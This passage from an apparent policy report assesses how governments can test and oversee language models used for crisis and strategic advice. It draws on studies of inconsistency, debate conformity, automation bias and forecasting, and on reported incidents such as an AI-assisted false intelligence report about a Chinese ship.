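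Averaging ten runs is the most attractive of these options for an office that can't train a model, but it might help less if the model's answers hardly vary between runs. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so averaging removed few of its contradictions.

### Free-form advice in a crisis

An adviser in a crisis usually writes a recommendation, which is harder to compare with others than a probability is. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) described a confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan to five models and asked each to advise the president in its own words. For each model, they collected 20 replies to the same prompt, compared all 190 pairs and repeated the exercise 20 times.

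They measured differences with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of the words in two texts. Their inconsistency score is 1 minus BERTScore, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the scores, they altered ordinary answers in known ways. The average score was 0.08 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when they restructured sentences and 0.37 when they changed the meaning. They took 0.25 as the threshold at which two replies differ at least somewhat in substance.

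All five models gave replies that differed in substance, and the least consistent set of 20 replies averaged 0.73. GPT-4 was the least consistent model, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. In one pair of GPT-4 replies, which also scored 0.73, both proposed diplomacy through the United Nations. But one proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now, while the other proposed spending $200 million on automated defence systems and letting crews use flares or sound cannons against Chinese militia vessels. The score doesn't show which of these differences matters to an office, so someone has to read the replies.

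The researchers then set the temperature to 0, so that a model would normally give the same reply to a repeated prompt, and wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The replies still differed more than texts with the same meaning should. Rewording caused about as much inconsistency as repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and less for GPT-4. They left Claude out of this comparison. They claim in the abstract that rewording can cause more inconsistency than sampling for most models. The detailed results support this only at low temperatures, and mainly when the researchers also changed the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision.

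Even so, the rewording result shows a weakness of the repetition check, which takes the least effort. At temperature 0, a model can pass this check perfectly and still give two officers different advice because they worded the question differently.

These models are now old, and the closest test on newer ones uses multiple choice. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model's five answers to a crisis prompt all agreed 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 24% of prompts, the five answers were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from such prompts, so an official who asked only once might or might not have seen a nuclear threat.

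The shuffled order of the options explains little of this, since models picked each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

### Answers that are consistent and wrong

If the true chance that the ceasefire holds is 50%, a model that answers 90% for "holds" and 10% for "fails" still passes the opposite-event check. So does a model that answers 50% to every question, whatever the evidence. A model that is completely certain of one outcome can pass every check on probabilities. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), a study of training models against a simulated trader, concludes that larger models appear more coherent partly because they are more confident without good reason. Its measure of guaranteed profit can't distinguish this unjustified confidence from real coherence.

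Consistency checks catch some kinds of anchoring but not others. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their prompts, and one of the largest increases in contradictions came from a note in which the user gave a "gut" estimate of around 70%. The figure probably pulled the estimates for an event and its opposite in the same direction, so that they no longer added up to 100%. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also increased contradictions.

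But suppose the file contains an old memo predicting that the ceasefire will fail. The memo might lower the model's estimate for "holds" from 60% to 40% and raise the one for "fails" from 40% to 60%. The two estimates add up to 100% with or without the memo, so checking their sum won't reveal the error. If the model anchors on the memo every time, its answers will also be consistent across repetitions and rewordings. To find the error, testers have to remove the memo or replace it with one that predicts the opposite, as in the anchoring tests.

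### Asking models to reconsider or debate

An office might respond to a contradiction by asking the model to reconsider, or by having several copies discuss the question until they agree. Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2025), in *From Self-Check to Consensus*, warn that both methods often put consistency ahead of accuracy. They propose a method that works while the model is generating its answer, and report that it raised a small DeepSeek model's performance on a general knowledge benchmark by 12.4%. An office that buys a finished commercial model normally can't change how it generates answers.

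In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured the harm done when models agree with each other. Three copies of a model first answered a question separately. In one condition, they then read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds. In the other, they reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing the others'. The researchers tested three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters.

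Debate raised accuracy over a simple vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. The share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher after debate than after separate reconsideration. When a 2–1 split became unanimous, the dissenter had usually joined the majority, whether or not the majority was right.

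The researchers also calculated how many independent voters the three copies were worth:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the copies' being right or wrong. The three copies count as three voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the copies had first disagreed, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering separately. Agreement among three models after discussion may therefore be little more evidence than one model's answer.

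The transcript doesn't show how much persuasion took place. Batra and colleagues took copies that were about to change their answers, stopped them just after they had read the others' messages, and made them answer before writing any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the later one 65% of the time after debate, compared with 22% when the copy had seen no messages. Apparently, much of the written argument came after reading the others' messages had already determined the answer.

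*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied five copies of GPT-4o on questions where they disagreed. In 37% of cases, a copy changed its answer without any information from the others, so a changed answer during a debate doesn't prove that an argument caused it. Sharing full reasoning made individual copies more accurate, but their majority vote was no more accurate than when they reconsidered separately, and sharing used 57% more tokens.

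*Debate or Vote* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. It models each round as an update in which each copy counts the others' answers as evidence. Under those assumptions, a round does not change the copies' expected accuracy, because it only redistributes answers they already had. Real debates can do better if one copy finds an error that the others then recognise, but *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that majority pressure suppressed such corrections.

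An office should collect and save separate answers before any discussion. A reviewer can use a 2–1 split to decide where to look, and *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) argues that even one round of debate can erase the disagreement needed for a later check.

### Keeping beliefs stable over a long exchange

A model's estimate ought to change during a negotiation that lasts for weeks, so the tester has to distinguish justified changes from drift. *BayesBench* compares the model's belief after every turn with the correct one, but the correct belief can rarely be calculated in a negotiation. *BeliefShift* (2026) uses an Evidence Sensitivity Index to separate changes that follow new evidence from changes that come from the model's own bias. The paper concerns how well a model tracks a user's opinions across conversations, but an office could use the same distinction by requiring a dated source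 for every change in an estimate. If the estimated chance that a ceasefire holds falls from 60% to 45% and nobody can name a new report, the office should ask the model again in a fresh conversation.

*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) goes further and controls the updates. Its method, called CORE, sorts each new piece of evidence into one of three classes: commit, defer or ignore. Only "commit" changes the stored belief, and a gate between 0 and 1 sets how much. In simplified form:

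new odds = old odds × (strength of evidence)^gate

Suppose the odds that the ceasefire holds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, and a report should divide those odds by three. The probability falls to 33% with the gate at 1 and to 46% with the gate at 0.5. It stays at 60% if the method defers or ignores the report.

CORE is meant to keep a stable picture of a user's preferences, and it is untested in strategy. It could protect an estimate from repeated or ambiguous messages that an opponent sends to shift it. But a gate below 1 always shrinks any change to the estimate, so CORE could also worsen the slow updating that Sobotka and colleagues found late in games. An office that tries such a method should include strong late evidence in its tests to see whether the estimate still moves when it should.

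### Acting on the results

When answers conflict, the tester should first repeat each question and check the definitions. If the contradiction remains, they should see whether it affects the decision. In the ceasefire example, the model gives a 70% chance that the ceasefire holds when asked directly, but its answer to the opposite question implies 55%. Suppose the ministry would send unarmed monitors only if the chance were above 50%. Both figures support sending them, so staff can record the contradiction and continue if they have other grounds for trusting the estimates.

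If the threshold is 60%, the two figures support different decisions, and the model has not given a usable answer. Their average, 62.5%, is above the threshold, but it doesn't show which answer had the better evidence. An official should compare the reasons behind both answers, look for the missing facts and make the estimate without relying on either figure.

For written advice, staff should check whether the replies differ in ways that matter to officials. If some replies recommend withdrawing a ship and others recommend confronting the militia, staff can use them as a list of options but shouldn't present any one as the model's recommendation. If only some replies cross a limit that officials set in advance, such as a threat of nuclear force, the office should stop using the model for that kind of question until it has found the cause and repeated the test.

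Passing this check shows only that the model didn't contradict itself on those questions. It doesn't justify telling a minister that the estimate is reliable, giving the model a more consequential decision, or skipping the tests for anchoring and exploitation. The office needs a record of past cases with known outcomes to find out whether the model's 90% forecasts come true about 90% of the time.

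## Human review and limits on use

Every safeguard described so far requires a person to read the written steps, notice that two answers conflict, or reject a recommendation that looks sound. People do this unevenly, partly because they are short of time and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### A false report about a ship's cargo

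In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that AI had helped produce it.

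Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

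One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The military had aircraft in the air and armed personnel preparing to board the ship when officials took a closer look at the report. They found out how the analyst had produced it, discovered the mistake and called off the boarding.

The evidence for this is thin in places. CNN relied on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Retellings differ on whether two or four of the sources described the boarding preparations. Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their coverage does not corroborate it.

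Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and a strike in Minab, Iran. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

If CNN's account is right, human review prevented the boarding, but only at the last opportunity. The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest before writing anything, and whoever received the report could have asked where the identification came from. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which checks the report had passed, so it isn't known whether either of them did.

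The second use of AI, to put the claim into the standard format, may have done as much harm as the first. A cautious reader can recognize a chatbot's reply on a screen and treat it accordingly. In the standard format, the same false claim looked like the reports that commanders are used to trusting, which removed a reason to check it. As far as anyone has reported, the formatting added no other false facts.

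The sources also described pressures that make early checks less likely. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that, according to some officials, AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards and have no single standard for verifying the results.

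The mistake was closer to an invented fact than to a systematic reasoning weakness. Whether the ship carried nuclear components was a question of fact, and officials discovered the error once they examined the underlying intelligence. No published evidence shows that the chatbot anchored on an earlier figure or verdict. It drew on several sources and may have weighed them badly, but only a record of the prompt and the documents could show whether it did.

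### Invented references in a civil report

An Australian case had lower stakes and is better documented. In 2025, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. It had commissioned the review from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book outside her field. That book and several other works in the references did not exist, and the review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

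Deloitte issued a corrected report, which disclosed that its team had used a version of GPT-4o. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not publicly blame the model for the errors, though such models are known to make up references. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte and the department could both have looked up the references before publication. Rudge found the problem because he knew the field well enough to be surprised by a title that a general reviewer, reading for sense and style, would have accepted.

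An error in weighing the evidence would have been harder to catch. Suppose the chatbot had correctly described the ship's cargo as industrial valves, but put the chance of a nuclear purpose at 60% because the first document it read mentioned a weapons programme. If the evidence supported only 10%, the report would have been just as dangerous, even though every fact in it would have passed a check against its source.

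### How people use a model's advice

Experiments on automation bias have to include cases where the machine is wrong, because otherwise a person who accepts everything gets a perfect score. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct category.

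| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct. A manager who tested reviewers only on such cases would conclude that a junior reviewer was as good as a senior one. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category in more than half of those cases.

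The suggestion in that study was only a category, whereas a language model also supplies reasons. In another 2023 study, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because the figures in a spreadsheet pointed to one answer and the interview notes to another. About 84% of the consultants who worked without the model got the right answer, compared with about 70% of those who used it and about 60% of those who also received a short introduction to using it well.

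The result still matters even though a current model might solve that problem, because it concerns how capable people respond when a model is confidently wrong, and better models will still be wrong sometimes. It also casts doubt on brief training as a safeguard. The training may have taught people to get more from the model and thereby led them to trust it more.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. If the same holds in government, the riskiest period for an office may come after staff have become comfortable with a model but before they have seen it fail. The participants were members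 of the public, so the pattern might differ among trained analysts.

### Answering before seeing the model's view

One remedy is to make reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the model's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, along with two other ways of making people think before they accepted advice. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing people the machine's explanation did. However, people still relied on some wrong advice, and they liked the most effective designs least, so staff may work around such a rule.

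In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance, and some had to record a provisional answer before they saw the AI's findings. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

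Answering first therefore makes reviewers more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 80. If the reviewer never changes an answer, the office gets 80 right, 10 fewer than if it had relied on the model. Answering first helps if reviewers look at the evidence again when they disagree with the model. In Fogliato's study, reviewers who answered first were less inclined to take a second look with a colleague, so the office may have to require one whenever the two answers differ.

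Recording reviewers' first answers also shows whether review has any effect. If reviewers initially disagree with the model in 30 files and then switch to its answer in 29 of them, their final approvals add little information to the model's output. The model may have been right all 29 times, so the office needs some files for which it already knows the correct answer.

An organisation can estimate how often a reviewer catches errors by planting some in a training exercise. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The planted errors should include badly weighed judgements as well as invented facts.

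### Two reviewers who use the same model

Adding a second reviewer looks like an obvious improvement, and how much it helps depends almost entirely on whether the two make different mistakes.

Suppose 50 of an agency's reports each contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors finds 40 and misses 10. A second reviewer who works independently and also catches 80% finds 8 of those 10, leaving 2. But if both reviewers check the reports by asking the model that helped write them, the second will probably miss the same errors as the first, and nearly all 10 will remain.

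The cases in between follow from a standard formula. If each reviewer misses an error with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

probability that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.2, the probability that both reviewers miss an error is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so 2 + 8ρ of the original 50 errors remain. Independent reviewers (ρ = 0) leave 2 errors, reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 leave 6, and those with a correlation of 0.9 leave about 9. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the second reviewer's benefit, even though the procedure still formally counts as double review.

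A second review also delays some sound reports. If each reviewer wrongly holds back 5% of the sound reports, the first delays about 48 of the 950 and the second another 45. An independent second reviewer thus removes 8 errors but adds 45 delays. That is worthwhile for reports that might lead to a boarding, but not for routine summaries.

The same arithmetic explains false agreement between agencies. Suppose one suspicious ship in 100 carries nuclear components, and a model flags 90% of those ships and 5% of the others. A flag multiplies the odds that a ship carries components by 90/5 = 18, raising the probability from 1% to about 15%. If a second agency also flags the ship, using independent evidence and an equally accurate method whose errors are unrelated to the first, the odds rise by another factor of 18 and the probability reaches about 77%.

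If the second agency gave the same documents to the same model, it was nearly certain to get a flag once the first agency had one, so the probability stays near 15%. A commander who would board a ship only if the chance were above 50% should go ahead in the first case and hold back in the second, but might read in both briefings that two agencies agree.

The commander may not be able to tell from the tools' names whether they run on the same model. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Two agencies could therefore be using the same model under different names and interfaces.

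Using different models helps, but probably less than it seems to. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. The tests used benchmark questions with fixed answers, so the 60% figure can't be applied to intelligence reports, but the results give little support for treating agreement between two vendors' models as independent confirmation.

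Agencies can reduce the risk of double-counting evidence by attaching to each report a short record of the model and version, the documents it used, and which claims a person has checked against their sources. A reader who sees that two reports rely on the same documents and the same model can count them as one. The record also lets a second reviewer start from the original documents and reach a view without using any model.

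### What the rules require

The table sets out some rules and principles that bear on official use, including CRAFT, the principles that Fourie and colleagues proposed in 2026.

| Rule | Main demands | Exemptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 on federal use of AI (2025) | For "high-impact" uses: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained human oversight | Does not cover national security systems, and agencies can waive requirements |
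| Pentagon's responsible AI tenets (2021) | Oversight, verification and monitoring | A memo, not a department instruction |
| EU AI Act | For "high-risk" uses: risk management, accuracy and robustness, human oversight | Does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| UK government's AI Playbook (2025) | Meaningful human control at the right stages | Guidance, not law |
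| UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (2024) | Management of AI risks throughout a system's life, with senior officers responsible | Applies only to defence |
| CRAFT principles (2026) | Checks against original sources, testing by human experts | Voluntary |

The written rules for civil use are mostly stricter than those for military use, although an error in military use can do more damage. Under the EU's AI Act, a benefits office that uses a model to decide who qualifies for support will have to meet the high-risk requirements once they take effect, but a defence ministry that uses a purely military system to recommend boarding a ship will not. National rules may fill that gap, as JSP 936 does in Britain, but the Act doesn't require them to.

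The EU's law comes closest to addressing the problems in this section because it explicitly covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Developers of high-risk systems must enable human overseers to remain aware of this bias, and organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Requiring awareness is a modest step, given that experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more than half the time.

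The law also exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task for a decision. This may be reasonable for software that sorts documents, but it is riskier for a model that summarises a case, because the summary may leave something out.

None of the government rules in the table requires a test for anchoring, slow updating or exploitability. Several require testing or verification in general terms. An office could satisfy them by measuring how often a model answers ordinary cases correctly, without checking whether an earlier verdict in the file changes the model's advice. The expert testing that the CRAFT principles recommend could include tests for these weaknesses.

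### Rules in practice

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had found the Pentagon's responsible AI office badly understaffed, also examined how project teams apply the tenets. It surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to do so. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

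Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across the department, and some were at an early stage. The "don't know" answers are still worrying, because a team would need monitoring to discover that staff had stopped checking a system's output. Many of the ten projects built targeting or surveillance tools, so the survey shows little about ordinary use of chatbots.

The Responsible AI Working Council, which is meant to coordinate this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that they had faced problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no formal charter defining its responsibilities or how often it must meet.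 Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that service members need to recognise when they should not delegate a decision to a machine. The office that manages this education has three people, which makes it difficult to teach the whole force.

### Limits that don't depend on a reviewer's attention

A limit on use can work where human review fails, because it applies even when the reviewer is tired, rushed or convinced by the model's output. In 2024, the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI in national security. US agencies could not remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise.

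The second prohibition describes a case close to the ship report. With a clear warning at the top, commanders would have known from the start what officials discovered when aircraft were already in the air. But the word "solely" leaves a gap, because an analyst who chose the documents, asked the question and sent out the result could argue that the report was not based solely on AI. A better rule would cover any report in which a model supplied a fact that the decision depends on.

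The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, which the three senators criticised in their letter. They also wrote that professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No review process can guarantee that. In the example above, two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors still miss 2 of the 50. A more realistic standard would specify the checks a report must pass before anyone acts on it, with stricter checks for actions that are hard to reverse.

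A limit on AI also does not prevent errors that people make themselves. The senators' letter cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the Minab strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a different explanation for what appears to be the same strike. According to its sources, officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and analysts either missed public information about a school inside a Revolutionary Guard compound or failed to add it to the targeting database. Until investigators settle the cause, the strike is weak evidence for restricting AI in particular.

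A rule about evidence would have covered both cases by requiring someone other than the report's author to confirm the decisive fact from a current original source, and sign for it, before a boarding or a strike. That source was the cargo manifest for the ship, and it would have been recent images and an ordinary internet search for the compound, whether a model or an analyst had proposed the target.

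## Comparing the model with the people who would otherwise decide

If an office stops using its model after finding that it is prone to anchoring or that an opponent can steer it, an official will make the decisions instead. The office has probably never measured that official's weaknesses.

### The case for using models

People who want governments to use models can accept every weakness described so far. They argue that officials anchor and escalate too, that models read more and faster, that waiting has drawbacks, and that newer models keep doing better on tests while people stay much the same.

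Some of the earlier evidence supports using models. Random numbers swayed people's estimates, o4-mini cut its losses where people tend not to, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly stated more accurate beliefs than smaller models.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives the argument about speed from the viewpoint of a skilled human forecaster who used to doubt it. The forecaster still thinks models have worse judgement than people. But people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. A model can do a week of the forecaster's research in half an hour, and it needs judgement less if it can look up nearly everything. For one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

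Models are also cheaper and faster. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The company FutureSearch offers a model's forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. If the government in the river case has to buy water by Friday, a slightly worse forecast today is more useful than a better one next week.

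Dan Schwarz, co-founder of FutureSearch, expects that by 2030 today's decision-making will look like "complete Stone Age thinking", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Schwarz sells AI forecasts, and the forecaster above works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasting systems. They may be right, but their stake in AI forecasting is a reason to look at direct comparisons.

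### Experts and students in crisis exercises

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts. The experts, in 21 teams, advised an American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Each team first set the rules for opening fire, including whether a new AI weapon could fire by itself. Then the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team planned a response. Each model played the game 80 times, writing out a discussion among six advisers before choosing.

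GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically, but the experts also took aggressive action. The table shows how often each side did so in the second move.

| Players | After aggressive action in the first move | After de-escalation in the first move |
|---|---|---|
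| Expert teams | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.4% |

The experts' figures come from only 21 teams, so they are too uncertain to show that either model was more aggressive than the experts on this measure. The rates are also high partly because Lamparth and colleagues counted 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence.

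The discussions were the models' weakest point. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. Such a panel would have been of little use to a minister who wanted to hear a real argument. More recent models may do better, and these were instructed to imitate a human team, not to give the best advice they could. Lamparth and colleagues see some value in running wargames with models, because states could look for ways to avoid accidental escalation in far more scenarios than people have time to play. They leave open whether people or models would make fewer errors.

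*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with graduate students in four crisis exercises. The exercises were about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation. In every round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from three to six options.

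In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. That is hardly above chance, since choosing at random among three to six options would produce agreement of 17% to 33%.

The fall may come from the design, which had the models plan a whole crisis in advance instead of reacting to it as the students did. The students announced and discussed their first-round results before choosing again, whereas the prompt in the appendix asks the model for both rounds in a single reply. It also asks the model to choose for every actor, while each group of students chose for one.

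Students and models both chose more severe actions in the second round, though the students' increase was smaller. This supports the claim that people escalate too, although harsher measures may have been sensible as the crises developed. The study can't show who chose better, because the exercises had no agreed right answers. Agreement with people is not a measure of quality, as Solopova and colleagues note, because a model that always agreed with the students would also have made all their mistakes.

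### Playing against a predictable opponent

Simple games do have better and worse answers. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) had six models play rock, paper, scissors against two computer opponents with fixed habits, and compared their results with those of people in an earlier experiment. Each opponent followed its habit 80% of the time after a win or a loss. The table shows average wins minus the opponent's wins.

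| Opponent's habit | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its move after winning. After losing, plays the move that beats its last one | +2.01 | +4.50 |
| After winning, plays the move that its last one beats. Repeats its move after losing | +6.42 | −6.44 |

One habit explains much of both results. After losing, the models tended to switch to the move their last one would have beaten. For example, a model that lost with scissors against rock would next play paper. The first opponent usually repeats rock after a win, so paper beats it. The second usually switches from rock to scissors, so the model loses again. The models barely changed this habit when the opponent changed.

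People did adapt to the second opponent. They became over 20 percentage points more likely to repeat a winning move, which works because that opponent usually repeats a losing move. An office that tested only with the first opponent would have concluded that the models played better than people.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their results varied widely around the average. Claude 3.7 narrowly beat the second opponent, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished 20 wins behind. Zheng and colleagues found the same rigidity in the prisoner's dilemma. When the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rate rose from 27% to 38%, as it should if they care about future rounds. The models cooperated about 38% of the time in both cases.

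### Forecasting

Forecasting provides the most current evidence, and forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus still rated its professional human forecasters above AI systems and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

Metaculus's spring tournament was already very close. A team of ten professionals and a team of the strongest AI systems, or bots, answered the same 99 questions about events in the following weeks and months. Metaculus gave the bots a score of −1.25 against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

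The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which the average doesn't show. If the professionals won 64 of 100 questions by 10 points each and the bots won the other 36 by 15 points each, the bots' average would be only −1, even though they lost most of the questions. An office might prefer the professionals if it wants to be slightly more accurate most of the time, or the bots if it is more worried about a large miss. Nine of the ten professionals still had a higher total score than any single bot.

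On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, said it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars, according to Hindustan Times. His system beat those of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

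The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions looked only about four months ahead. The Cup also rewarded entrants for being closest to the truth for longest, which favours a system that can check the news at any hour. A ministry that needs a single estimate on a fixed date would benefit less from such frequent updating.

Superforecasters are a harder comparison. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's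 *Not So Fast* emphasizes this weakness. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness itself and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, points out that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on market questions, and that this price is already a good forecast. By 11 August, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had scored worse than the market price, and none had clearly beaten it. A high rank may therefore come in large part from staying close to the price, and most questions in a foreign ministry have no market price.

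Some papers claim that models matched superforecasters earlier, but they tested the models on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of this research, questions those results because information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

Even a perfect score on ordinary forecasts would not show that a forecaster can predict what would happen under each policy choice. A government deciding whether to rely on the river agreement needs to know how likely the neighbour is to keep it in either case. Suppose the chance is 70% if the government relies on the agreement and 20% if it hedges, because the neighbour takes hedging as an insult. With the original payoffs, relying is worth 2 + 4 × 0.7 = 4.8 and hedging 5 − 2 × 0.2 = 4.6, so the government should rely. A forecaster who thinks the government is equally likely to rely or hedge would correctly put the overall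 chance of compliance at 45%. If the government used that figure for both options, relying would seem to be worth 3.8 and hedging 4.1, and it would wrongly choose to hedge.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional forecasts. These forecasts can also mislead. If the government relies on the agreement only in years when relations are good, compliance will be higher in those years even if the reliance does nothing to cause it. Researchers at the institute are studying this with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

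### Why equal error rates don't settle the choice

Suppose a fair test shows that a ministry's model and its officials each make a serious error in 10% of cases. The two could still pose different risks, so equal error rates alone don't justify using whichever is cheaper.

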